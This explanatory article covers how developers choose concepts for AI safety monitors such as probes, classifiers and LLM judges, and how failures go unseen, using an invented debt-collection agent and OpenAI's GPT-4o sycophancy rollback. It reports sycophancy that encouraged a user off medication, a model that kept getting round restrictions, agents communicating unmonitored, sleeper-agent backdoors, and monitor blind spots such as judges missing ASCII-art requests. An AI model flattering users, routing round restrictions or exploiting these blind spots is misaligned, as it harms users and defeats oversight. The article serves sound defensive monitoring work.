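# Choosing which safety-critical concepts to monitor in AI models, and what goes unseen when one is missed

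## What does it mean to monitor a model for concepts, and why must someone choose them?

Concept monitoring means checking a language model, while people are using it, for properties that someone has named beforehand, such as a threat in the model's output, an attempt to deceive, or a request for somebody's card number. Each property is a concept, and a monitor is any system that checks for concepts and raises an alarm when it finds one. Developers add monitors as a second line of defence because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some monitors read text, some read the actions an AI agent takes with software tools, and some read the numbers the model computes internally while producing its answer.

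Someone has to choose which concepts to monitor. Suppose a debt-collection firm lets an AI agent write to people who owe money, and monitors the agent for threats, deception and requests for payment details. Staff at the firm, or at the company that sold it the monitors, chose those concepts, defined them and collected examples of each. If the agent tells a debtor's employer about the debt, it does real harm, but quite possibly no alarm goes off, because nobody included the disclosure of private information among the concepts to monitor.

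### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes a long row of numbers, called activations, and updates that row layer by layer, mixing in information from the surrounding text. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Patterns across the whole row often correspond to something a person could name, though single numbers rarely do. A very simple classifier can detect these patterns.

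Such a classifier is a probe. The simplest sort, a linear probe, has one weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function known as the sigmoid:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, d is the number of activations and b is the constant. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold its operator has set.

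The calculation is easy to follow with three activations in place of 4,096. Let a threat probe have weights 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and a constant of −1.0. One of the agent's messages produces the activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The products are 2.4, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to 1.7; with the constant the total is 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. Another message produces 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, for a total of −0.6 and a score of about 0.35. With the threshold at 0.5, the first message sets off the alarm and the second does not. With the threshold at 0.8, neither does. (A real message has many tokens, so the designer must also decide whether to average the activations over all of them, take only the last token's, or combine them in some cleverer way.)

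The weights are learned from labelled examples, and someone has to choose which concept the labels mark. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a probe for ambition. They wrote a definition, took sentences from old books as templates, and had a language model write two new sentences from each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah merely needs the followers to see something. A second prompted model checked the labels, and the researchers kept a pair only if that model labelled one sentence ambitious and the other not. Training on the resulting 11,854 examples adjusted the weights until ambitious sentences scored high and the others low.

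Without the pairing, every ambitious sentence might have contained the word "goal", and a probe could have reached high accuracy by responding to that word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this weakness in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. They add that an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

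For an alarm, detecting that a concept is present can be enough. The survey's example is a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. To build a probe for it, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and used the difference between the two average activations as the probe's weights. The probe separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though its examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart in this model's activations that many different sets of weights would have separated them. A failure that nobody planted may not stand out so clearly, so this method may not remove the need to collect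 examples for every concept.

Probes began as a research tool. In the years after 2015, researchers trained them to find out whether a layer's activations carried information such as sentence length or syntactic category. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer contributes. Later work turned to safety-relevant properties such as truthfulness and deception. By 2026, probes were being used to monitor models as they ran. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes agents whose probes flag a malicious request before the agent acts on it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes for cyber-attack requests into its Gemini models.

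### Monitors that read text

The older approach is a text classifier, a separate model trained on labelled prompts and replies, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. A newer approach is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a given text is a problem.

A probe is cheaper to run than a judge because it reuses activations that the model has already computed, whereas Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the price of every exchange. Text classifiers and judges also rely on what the model writes, which is a drawback if the text is misleading. A probe avoids that problem, but its weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one model, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that developers change their models often. *Activation Monitoring*, which compared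 probes with text classifiers, found that their errors were uncorrelated, so one will often catch what the other misses, which is a reason to use both.

That helps only with concepts on the list. A threat probe and a threat classifier may each catch threats the other misses, but neither was built to detect the letter to the debtor's employer. The labelled examples determine what a probe detects, the categories in the training data determine what a text classifier detects, and the prompt determines what a judge detects.

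Someone also has to choose what a judge looks for, because a prompt that simply asks whether a text is harmful may miss other concepts. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 text monitors from 17 developers. The researchers gave all the judges a prompt about harm, then included a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads to take control of it. The best judge caught 69.2% of the injections. Two small detectors built to catch injections found 92.1% and 95.6%, the latter with many more false alarms. The researchers caution that a prompt about injection might have narrowed the gap, but they did not try one. If it would have, the judges missed some injections because their prompt asked about harm instead.

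Two other approaches are meant to work without a list. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to represent activations using only a few features from a large dictionary. They yield many detectors at once, but Abdelwahab and colleagues object that nobody can specify in advance which concepts those will detect. Unsupervised monitoring searches for unusual behaviour without a named misbehaviour in mind. In *Hodoscope* (2026), a system of this kind, a human reviewer decides whether anything it flags is a problem.

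### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of cases of a concept that its monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall. In the *BELLS-O* comparison, the commercial product Lakera Guard came close to flagging everything when tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. It flagged 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks and 81.9% of harmless requests with similar wording.

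An average can also hide large differences between types of harm. In the same study, OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful requests overall, but 95% of those involving physical harm and 38% of those involving harmful manipulation.

The chance of a false alarm grows when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks of a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

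Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often want a single number that doesn't. They usually use AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.0. Suppose two threats score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The threat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a threat and a harmless message, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5 would catch one of the two threats and raise one false alarm.

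AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors but is a poor guide to what any of them will catch. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with the wording of the text, on a benchmark of high-stakes messages. The monitor's AUROC was 0.957, but it caught 64% of the cases at the threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%. The AUROC can be high despite this because it covers every possible threshold, including many at which false alarms would overwhelm reviewers.

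Even choosing the threshold takes data. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The chance that more than 5% of harmless cases in general would exceed it is at most 0.95^m, because all m cases would have to fall in the lower 95% of scores. Bringing that chance below 5% takes at least 59 cases. One of Gao's experiments, with an agent operating a web browser, had 23, so Gao could not justify any threshold for the probe even though its AUROC was 0.87.

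### How a failure goes unseen

The debt-collection agent can slip past its monitors in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The model's misconduct, like the letter to the employer, may match no concept on the list. Then no monitor produces a relevant score, and the only remedy is for someone to think of the concept and add it.

A concept may be on the list but defined too narrowly. If the definition of "threat" covers only violence, labellers following it would mark a message that threatens to report a debtor's family to the immigration authorities as harmless. Adding more examples labelled by the same definition will not help, so someone has to rewrite the definition and relabel the data.

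Even if the definition is sound, the training examples may omit a kind of case. If every example was a short message, the probe may miss a threat within a long correspondence. Kramár and colleagues found this weakness in probes trained on short inputs. Judges aren't trained on a set of examples for each concept, but they can also miss harmful content in an unfamiliar form. When Waibl and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge, it caught 89.5% of plainly worded harmful requests and 11.6% of those that the researchers had redrawn as ASCII art, pictures of letters made from keyboard characters.

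Finally, the monitor may respond to the threat but score it below the threshold. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict if an agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read. The monitor ranked attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

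An ordinary test set will reveal a threshold that is too high. It is much less likely to reveal a definition that is too narrow or a gap in the examples, because developers usually draw the test cases from the same collection as the training cases and label them under the same definition. The immigration threat is then missing or mislabeled in both sets, so measured recall stays high.

### Coverage times recall

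Coverage, c, is the share of failures that fall under at least one monitored concept. Let r be the average recall on those failures. If failures outside the list trigger nothing, then

share of failures caught = c × r

Take 1,000 failures, with c = 0.80 and r = 0.95. The list covers 800 of them and the monitors catch 760, or 76%. Of the 240 that get away, 40 do so because a monitor missed them and 200 because there was no monitor for them. The developer can now work on the monitors or on the list:

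| Coverage (c) | Recall (r) | Caught | Missed, no concept on the list | Missed by a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 79.2% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 85.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |

Raising recall to 0.99 removes four fifths of the monitors' own misses and adds 3.2 points to the share of failures caught. Raising coverage to 0.90 adds 9.5 points. With the original list, even perfect recall could not take the total above 80%. More generally, an extra point of coverage adds r points to the share of failures caught and an extra point of recall adds c, so a point of coverage adds more whenever coverage is lower than recall. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each point is to gain.

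The formula is a simplification. An unlisted failure may set off a monitor for something related. If a share u of unlisted failures does so, the total becomes c × r + (1 − c) × u, and with u = 0.3 the first row of the table rises from 76% to 82%. The average recall must also be weighted by how often each concept comes up in practice. *BELLS-O* has 100 harmful requests in every category, so a company whose users mostly attempt manipulation should expect recall from OpenAI's moderation service to be closer to 38% than to 74.1%. Defining a concept such as "threats" narrowly also lowers c, even though the word is still on the list.

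The larger difficulty is that c is usually unknown. A developer can estimate r by holding back some labelled examples and counting how many the monitor flags. Estimating c would require a count of all failures, including those that set off no alarm and that nobody noticed. The underlying problem, as *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) states, is that people often do not know which harmful behaviours to look for. The 0.80 in the table is invented, and most developers have no measured figure to replace it.

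## What happens when a concept is left off the list?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. The company then explained how its checks had missed the problem. The gap was in its evaluations, the tests it runs on a model before release, and not in activation probes or other monitors of live conversations. But the case is still relevant to monitoring, because an evaluation also measures only what somebody has written test cases for.

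### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one of the user reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking the truth.

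The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The problem arose in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

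Nothing OpenAI measured before the launch showed this. Its offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on malicious users. In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model felt it was "slightly off", but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

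OpenAI admits that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy. The people deciding on the launch therefore weighed favorable metrics against the impressions of a few expert testers, and they relied on the metrics. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

The A/B tests may have been worse than uninformative. They counted thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. If it did here, the same kind of clicks that had pushed the model towards flattery in training would also have tended to raise its score in testing.

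### Known, but not tracked

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, though that work was not yet part of the deployment process. Georgetown Law points out that public test sets for sycophancy also existed, including one from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

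A company can therefore forbid a behaviour, discuss it and study it, and still have no test for it that could hold up a release. To fix this, the company mostly has to decide to turn the rule into test cases, choose a passing score and let a bad result block the launch. Much of what OpenAI promised after the rollback was of this kind. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block launches.

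A concept nobody has thought of is a different problem, because there are no rules to turn into tests and no examples to label. If nobody at the debt-collection firm has thought that the agent might write to a debtor's employer, the firm can't decide to test for it. Someone must first discover the behaviour, either by searching for unusual conduct or by hearing about the harm.

It isn't always obvious which of the two problems a company has. A debt collection lawyer might think of disclosure to employers within minutes, while the engineer writing the list might never think of it. In that case the concept is unknown only to whoever wrote the list, and asking more people may be enough to find it.

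Concepts can also be removed from a list. Georgetown Law notes that ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a new version of the framework it uses to assess risks before release, which no longer included "mass manipulation".

### What OpenAI added, and what the tests found

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in August 2025 in the *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for its next main model. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying ones. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model was in effect trained on something close to the test.

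In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it was still researching emotional dependency and mental distress, and that both were hard to measure, partly because such conversations appeared to be rare. So when GPT-5 launched, the company knew of two more concepts that it did not yet test for.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the tests in October. One checks for answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, the other for unsafe answers to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them on an updated model launched on 3 October and, retrospectively, on the 15 August model. Each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. The last row is a simple average of the scores for the eleven categories OpenAI was already testing.

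| Test | 15 August model | 3 October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Average of the eleven existing categories | 0.810 | 0.864 |

The August model scored worst in the two categories that had no tests when it launched. Including them lowers the same model's average from 0.81 to 0.75. These two categories also improved the most later, by 0.65 and 0.47, compared with an average of about 0.05 for the categories that already had tests.

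Some of this contrast comes from how OpenAI made the tests. It built them around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so a low first score is partly by design and is little guide to ordinary use. It also used the same detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model and to measure it. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and some of them compared answers directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that they found 39% fewer undesired answers in difficult mental-health conversations and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. These gains are smaller than those in the table, though the comparison was with GPT-4o, not the August model. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

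The conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April rollback, put the company's weekly users at 500 million. The two percentages would then be about 350,000 and 750,000 people.

Both tests then became part of OpenAI's standard checks before a release. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the emotional-reliance test, although early figures from live traffic suggested that the Thinking model had improved. In August, OpenAI had no such test to reveal a drop like this. By 2026 it had added simulated users whose replies depend on the model's answers, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September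 2026, improved on its predecessor in both areas.

Outsiders can check little of this. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document contained "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond category names. A reader who knows only that a category is called "emotional reliance" cannot tell which kinds of dependence it covers, and so cannot judge whether the definition is too narrow.

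### Gaps that OpenAI named in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". Staff had been using a new model that could work unattended for very long periods, and OpenAI paused access after seeing the failures. Earlier models had usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way round it.

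OpenAI points out that many safety controls judge one action at a time, but some of these failures were sequences of steps that each looked acceptable. A longer list of concepts would not have been enough, because a monitor that checks each action separately cannot detect a plan spread over hours. Whoever defines a concept must also decide how much of the model's work the monitor will read.

OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures and built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it. It tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier cases. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. The replay is evidence of better recall on failures that people had already seen, but it cannot show how many other kinds of failure there are.

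The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discloses that OpenAI's agents sometimes communicate with other agents working for the same user. Staff had noticed this in internal testing, but OpenAI writes that none of the measurements it reports on communication between agents captures it. Sycophancy was similarly known but unmeasured in April 2025, but this time OpenAI disclosed the gap when it released the model. The company had also raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks in its internal coding work from six to eleven.

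Five months earlier, OpenAI had directly tested how its monitor handles a missing category, as described in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The monitor is an LLM judge that reads the work of coding agents and gives each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. Researchers took cases whose category they knew, removed that category entirely or almost entirely from the judge's prompt, and ran the judge again. Of the cases that had been at severity 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. With its full prompt, the judge had rated 97.6% of a small set of known severity-3 cases at 3 or above.

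So the judge rarely missed a case entirely when its concept was left out, but it rated more than half of the serious cases below the level that people mainly read. Other monitors may do worse. A judge can draw on a general idea of misconduct, and this one also had a catch-all category, but a probe trained on threats has neither. A new kind of failure may also be harder to recognise than the removed categories, which OpenAI had already thought of. In the same document, OpenAI reports that it found no novel severe misalignment when it tested GPT-5.5 on coding work. Given the experiment's results, that finding is rather weak evidence about kinds of misconduct missing from the prompt.

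Reading the lower-rated cases as well would recover many of the lost ones, but there would be many more cases to review. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above and flagged 13.62% of the tasks, about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2. OpenAI wrote in April that it was developing further stages of monitoring to pick out the unusual cases among these lower-rated ones.

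### An absent monitor looks like a quiet one

Suppose the debt-collection firm receives a weekly report showing no threats, deception or requests for payment details by its agent. The agent looks well behaved. The report also shows no alarms about private information, but only because nobody built a monitor for it.

Silence is worth something only if a failure would probably have broken it. Say the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent disclosed somebody's debt this week. Suppose also that it has a monitor for disclosures with a recall of 0.95, which for simplicity never raises a false alarm. If the monitor stays quiet, the chance that there was a disclosure falls to

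0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 1.2%

Without the monitor, there will be no alarm whether or not the agent disclosed anything. The 0.05 becomes 1, so the result is 20%, the same as the firm's starting estimate. A manager who takes the lack of an alarm as good news is therefore right only if the monitor is running.

When OpenAI decided to release an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it had good results on other measures but no sycophancy score. A poor score would have counted against the update, but because sycophancy wasn't measured, it had no effect on the overall results.

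OpenAI found out about April's sycophancy within days because it was conspicuous and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Blind spots aren't always discovered this way. A debtor may never learn that an agent wrote to his employer, and someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that the April sycophancy was obvious, and that models may develop a more skilful kind that is harder to detect.

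### The failures that remain

Coverage and recall also determine what the remaining failures are made of. In the earlier example, with coverage of 0.80 and recall of 0.95, the monitors catch 76 failures in every 100. Of the 24 they miss, 4 involve a listed concept and 20, or 83%, are unlisted. In general,

unlisted share of the missed failures = (1 − c) / (1 − c × r)

Better monitors increase this share. With recall at 0.99, 96% of the missed failures involve unlisted concepts, and the total number missed falls by only 13%.

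Repairs have a similar effect. Suppose the developer traces every failure that set off an alarm and trains the model until those 76 no longer happen. If nothing else changes and the monitors miss the same 4 as before, the next report will contain no alarms, while 24 of the original 100 failures continue. This is real progress, but anyone who judges the model by its alarms will think the problem is solved, and the monitoring results won't show where to look next.

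Even if 30% of unlisted failures set off a monitor for some related concept, 78% of the missed failures are unlisted. The repair example also assumes that fixing one behaviour does not affect the others. Training a model not to make threats may make it more considerate in general, which would remove some unlisted failures too. Changes to a model can also cause unlisted failures. In GPT-4o, several changes that had each looked like an improvement together produced a failure that OpenAI had no test for.

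## How do people draw up the list of concepts?

Developers draw candidate concepts from published taxonomies of harm, datasets of harmful text, formal hazard analysis, expert knowledge, and past incidents. Many lists mix these sources. Each source tends to omit different harms, so one often includes a harm that another lacks.

### From policies and hazard taxonomies

The quickest method is to start from a hazard taxonomy, a published list of categories of harm that companies use to write policies, tests and classifiers. A developer removes the categories that cannot arise in the product, adds whatever the company's own rules forbid, and defines each category on the resulting list.

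MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes a widely known list of hazards with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, launched in December 2024. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, divides the hazards into physical, nonphysical (psychological, social or economic damage) and contextual (dependent on the situation). Four of the twelve categories are crimes: violent, nonviolent and sex-related ones, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, sexual content, and specialized advice. MLCommons has written over 24,000 test prompts per language, about 2,000 for each category.

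An earlier version of the taxonomy had thirteen hazards. According to AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, the trial benchmark tested only seven of them. A company that copied that version would have had ready-made tests for only about half the hazards on its list.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects other people's taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks extracted from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. Different authors use the same word for different concerns. They also use different words for the same concern, so the number of distinct risks is smaller than 1,725.

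| Taxonomy | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | 13 hazards, 7 tested | Trial chatbot benchmark |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 hazards | Chatbot benchmark |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 7 domains, 24 subdomains, 1,725 risks | Reference database of AI risks |

The repository had about 700 risks in 23 subdomains in 2024. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) counted over 1,600 in 24 subdomains in December 2025. The addition of only one subdomain is weak evidence that the broad kinds of risk are mostly known, because anyone who files new entries under existing headings will tend to find that they fit.

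Copying a single taxonomy is riskier than it looks. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that the most complete framework the MIT team reviewed in 2024 mentioned just 70% of the risks they had documented. A company that had picked the best list available would still have missed three in ten. (This is a share of kinds of risk, not of failures, so it isn't an estimate of coverage.)

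A taxonomy's omissions depend on its purpose. AI Alliance explains that the MLCommons hazards are mostly activities that are illegal in most countries. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that AILuminate primarily measures responses to malicious or vulnerable users. A model that treats an ordinary customer badly without breaking the law can easily fall outside both descriptions. The MIT repository is much broader, but some of its domains, such as socioeconomic and environmental harm, include risks that may never show up in a single conversation.

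### A category is not yet a concept

People use the categories in a taxonomy to sort harms. A probe needs something narrower, a property that an annotator can mark as present or absent in a text and that the model's activations reflect.

Some categories are too wide for a single probe. *AILuminate* defines specialized advice to include elections, finance, health and law. Bad advice about a polling station and bad advice about chest pain have little in common except that both are advice. A probe has only one set of weights, so one trained on all four subjects may learn to detect advice in general and flag a lot of harmless help. Separate probes for each subject would probably work better, and each would need its own examples.

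Other categories are easy to mistake for topics. The MLCommons definition of violent crimes covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse them. A history of a massacre shares the topic but doesn't endorse the killing. If the harmful examples are all about killing and the harmless ones are all about cooking, the probe will learn to recognise killing as a topic and will flag the history too. The developer needs pairs of examples on the same subject, one endorsing the crime and one not, like the pairs with and without ambition that the Toronto researchers used.

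Contextual hazards are harder still. The same sentence about a maximum dose may be safe to give a nurse but dangerous to give a patient who has talked about suicide. If nothing in the model's input shows which of them is asking, no probe can distinguish the two cases.

One line in a taxonomy usually turns into several concepts. A debt-collection firm might break "privacy" into "reveals a debt to a third party", "gives out a home address" and "repeats medical details the debtor mentioned". The firm would get the broad category from the taxonomy, but would have to think of specific cases, such as telling a third party, itself.

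### From a dataset

A developer can also collect texts that people have already labelled as safe or unsafe, and have a language model extract the concepts. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They needed a common vocabulary of concepts to explain why annotators disagree about which texts are unsafe, not to build a monitor.

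They started with BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and model replies with safety labels. For each text, they asked GPT-4o to list all the words and phrases relevant to its safety. An embedding model then turned every phrase into a row of numbers, so that a program could compare meanings using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_n·b_n) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the row a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Phrases with similar meanings usually score near 1. For example, the two-number rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 3/5 = 0.6. The researchers treated phrases scoring above 0.8 as near-duplicates, so they would have pruned one of the first pair and kept both of the second. They then clustered the remaining phrases and had GPT-4o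 name each cluster, which left 483 concepts. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition".

The published list includes "coercion", "human trafficking" and "evasion techniques", but also "rooms", "music genre", "meat-based meals" and "adjectives". "Disease" and "diseases" are both on it despite the pruning, probably because near-duplicates were removed before GPT-4o named the clusters. Anyone using the list for monitoring would have to discard a lot of it by hand.

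Still, the vocabulary carries over to other data fairly well. The researchers fitted simple models that predict a safety label from the concepts in a text. With labels from GPT-4o, accuracy was 81% on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails and 74% on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. With the datasets' own labels, it fell from 90% to 76%. The researchers call the overall drop minimal. But WildGuardMix, like BeaverTails, is a collection of prompts and replies labelled for harm, so the test doesn't measure how well the vocabulary would work on other kinds of text, such as letters written by an agent.

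#### Why a missing harm stays missing

Every concept on the list comes from a phrase that GPT-4o found in some text. The later steps delete or combine phrases, so they can't add a harm that none of the texts contained. Naming a cluster can widen it slightly, since "ammunition" covers shells and cartridges as well as bullets, but text about bullets in BeaverTails won't produce the concept "tells an employer about a debt".

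A bigger dataset helps only if the harm occurs where the data comes from. If the harm appears in one text in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 texts has about a 5% chance (0.9999^30,000) of containing no case. But if the dataset consists of questions put to a chatbot, and the harm arises only when an agent sends letters, a sample of any size will miss it.

The list can also miss a harm that is present in the data, because GPT-4o looked for words and phrases, and some harms lie in what a reply does rather than in any particular word. The researchers deliberately recorded what a text mentions but not whether the mention is harmful, because they wanted to see how different annotators judged the same facts. A monitor built on their "weapons" concept would therefore also respond to harmless mentions of weapons, such as those in a museum catalogue.

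The researchers adapted the method for another dataset, DICES, which has 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the model's reply, not the user's prompt, so the researchers seeded the list with existing safety categories and added concepts for what each side was doing, such as "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: encouraging the user". This list has 54 entries and is much more like something a person might monitor. The researchers advise starting with the data, studying edge cases and disagreements, and combining the language model's suggestions with additions by hand.

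Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, extracted concepts for robots in a similar way. A model that reads images and text listed the objects in the robot's training scenes and instructions, and a language model scored each concept's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers argue that only a few concepts are dangerous for a robot, because physics limits what it can do. However, listing and scoring concepts one at a time could easily miss the danger in one of their own test cases, an instruction to heat a metal mug in a microwave, because neither object is especially dangerous by itself.

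### From the harm backwards

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries start from the accident they want to avoid. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they work back to the actions that could lead to it. The method came out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which no single part had failed.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines the basic terms. A loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated. A hazard is a system state that could lead to a loss. A controller is any software, person or organisation that can act on the system, and an unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard. The analyst lists losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for unsafe control actions, and then asks what could cause each one.

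*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals why. The table follows the paper's reasoning, then applies the same steps to the invented debt-collection agent.

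| Step | Calendar agent | Debt-collection agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder and value | The user values privacy | The debtor values privacy |
| Loss | Private information leaks | The employer learns of the debt |
| Unsafe behaviour | An email to colleagues includes private details | A letter to someone else mentions the debt |
| Requirement | Emails give only essential details unless the user agrees | Letters to third parties do not mention the debt |
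| Signal to watch | Private event details going into an outgoing email | Debt details in a message not addressed to the debtor |

The last row is what a monitor needs. It also shows that the signal doesn't have to be in the activations, because a program can compare the addressee with the debtor's name.

The researchers also considered the other attendees, who want to know promptly when the meeting moves, so they added a second requirement that the agent must email every attendee after each change. A list of forbidden content would be unlikely to include this requirement, because the failure is an email that the agent never sends. STPA analysts routinely look for such omissions. In the version of the checklist used in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), the analyst asks of each action whether harm could follow if it were absent, incorrect,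 mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

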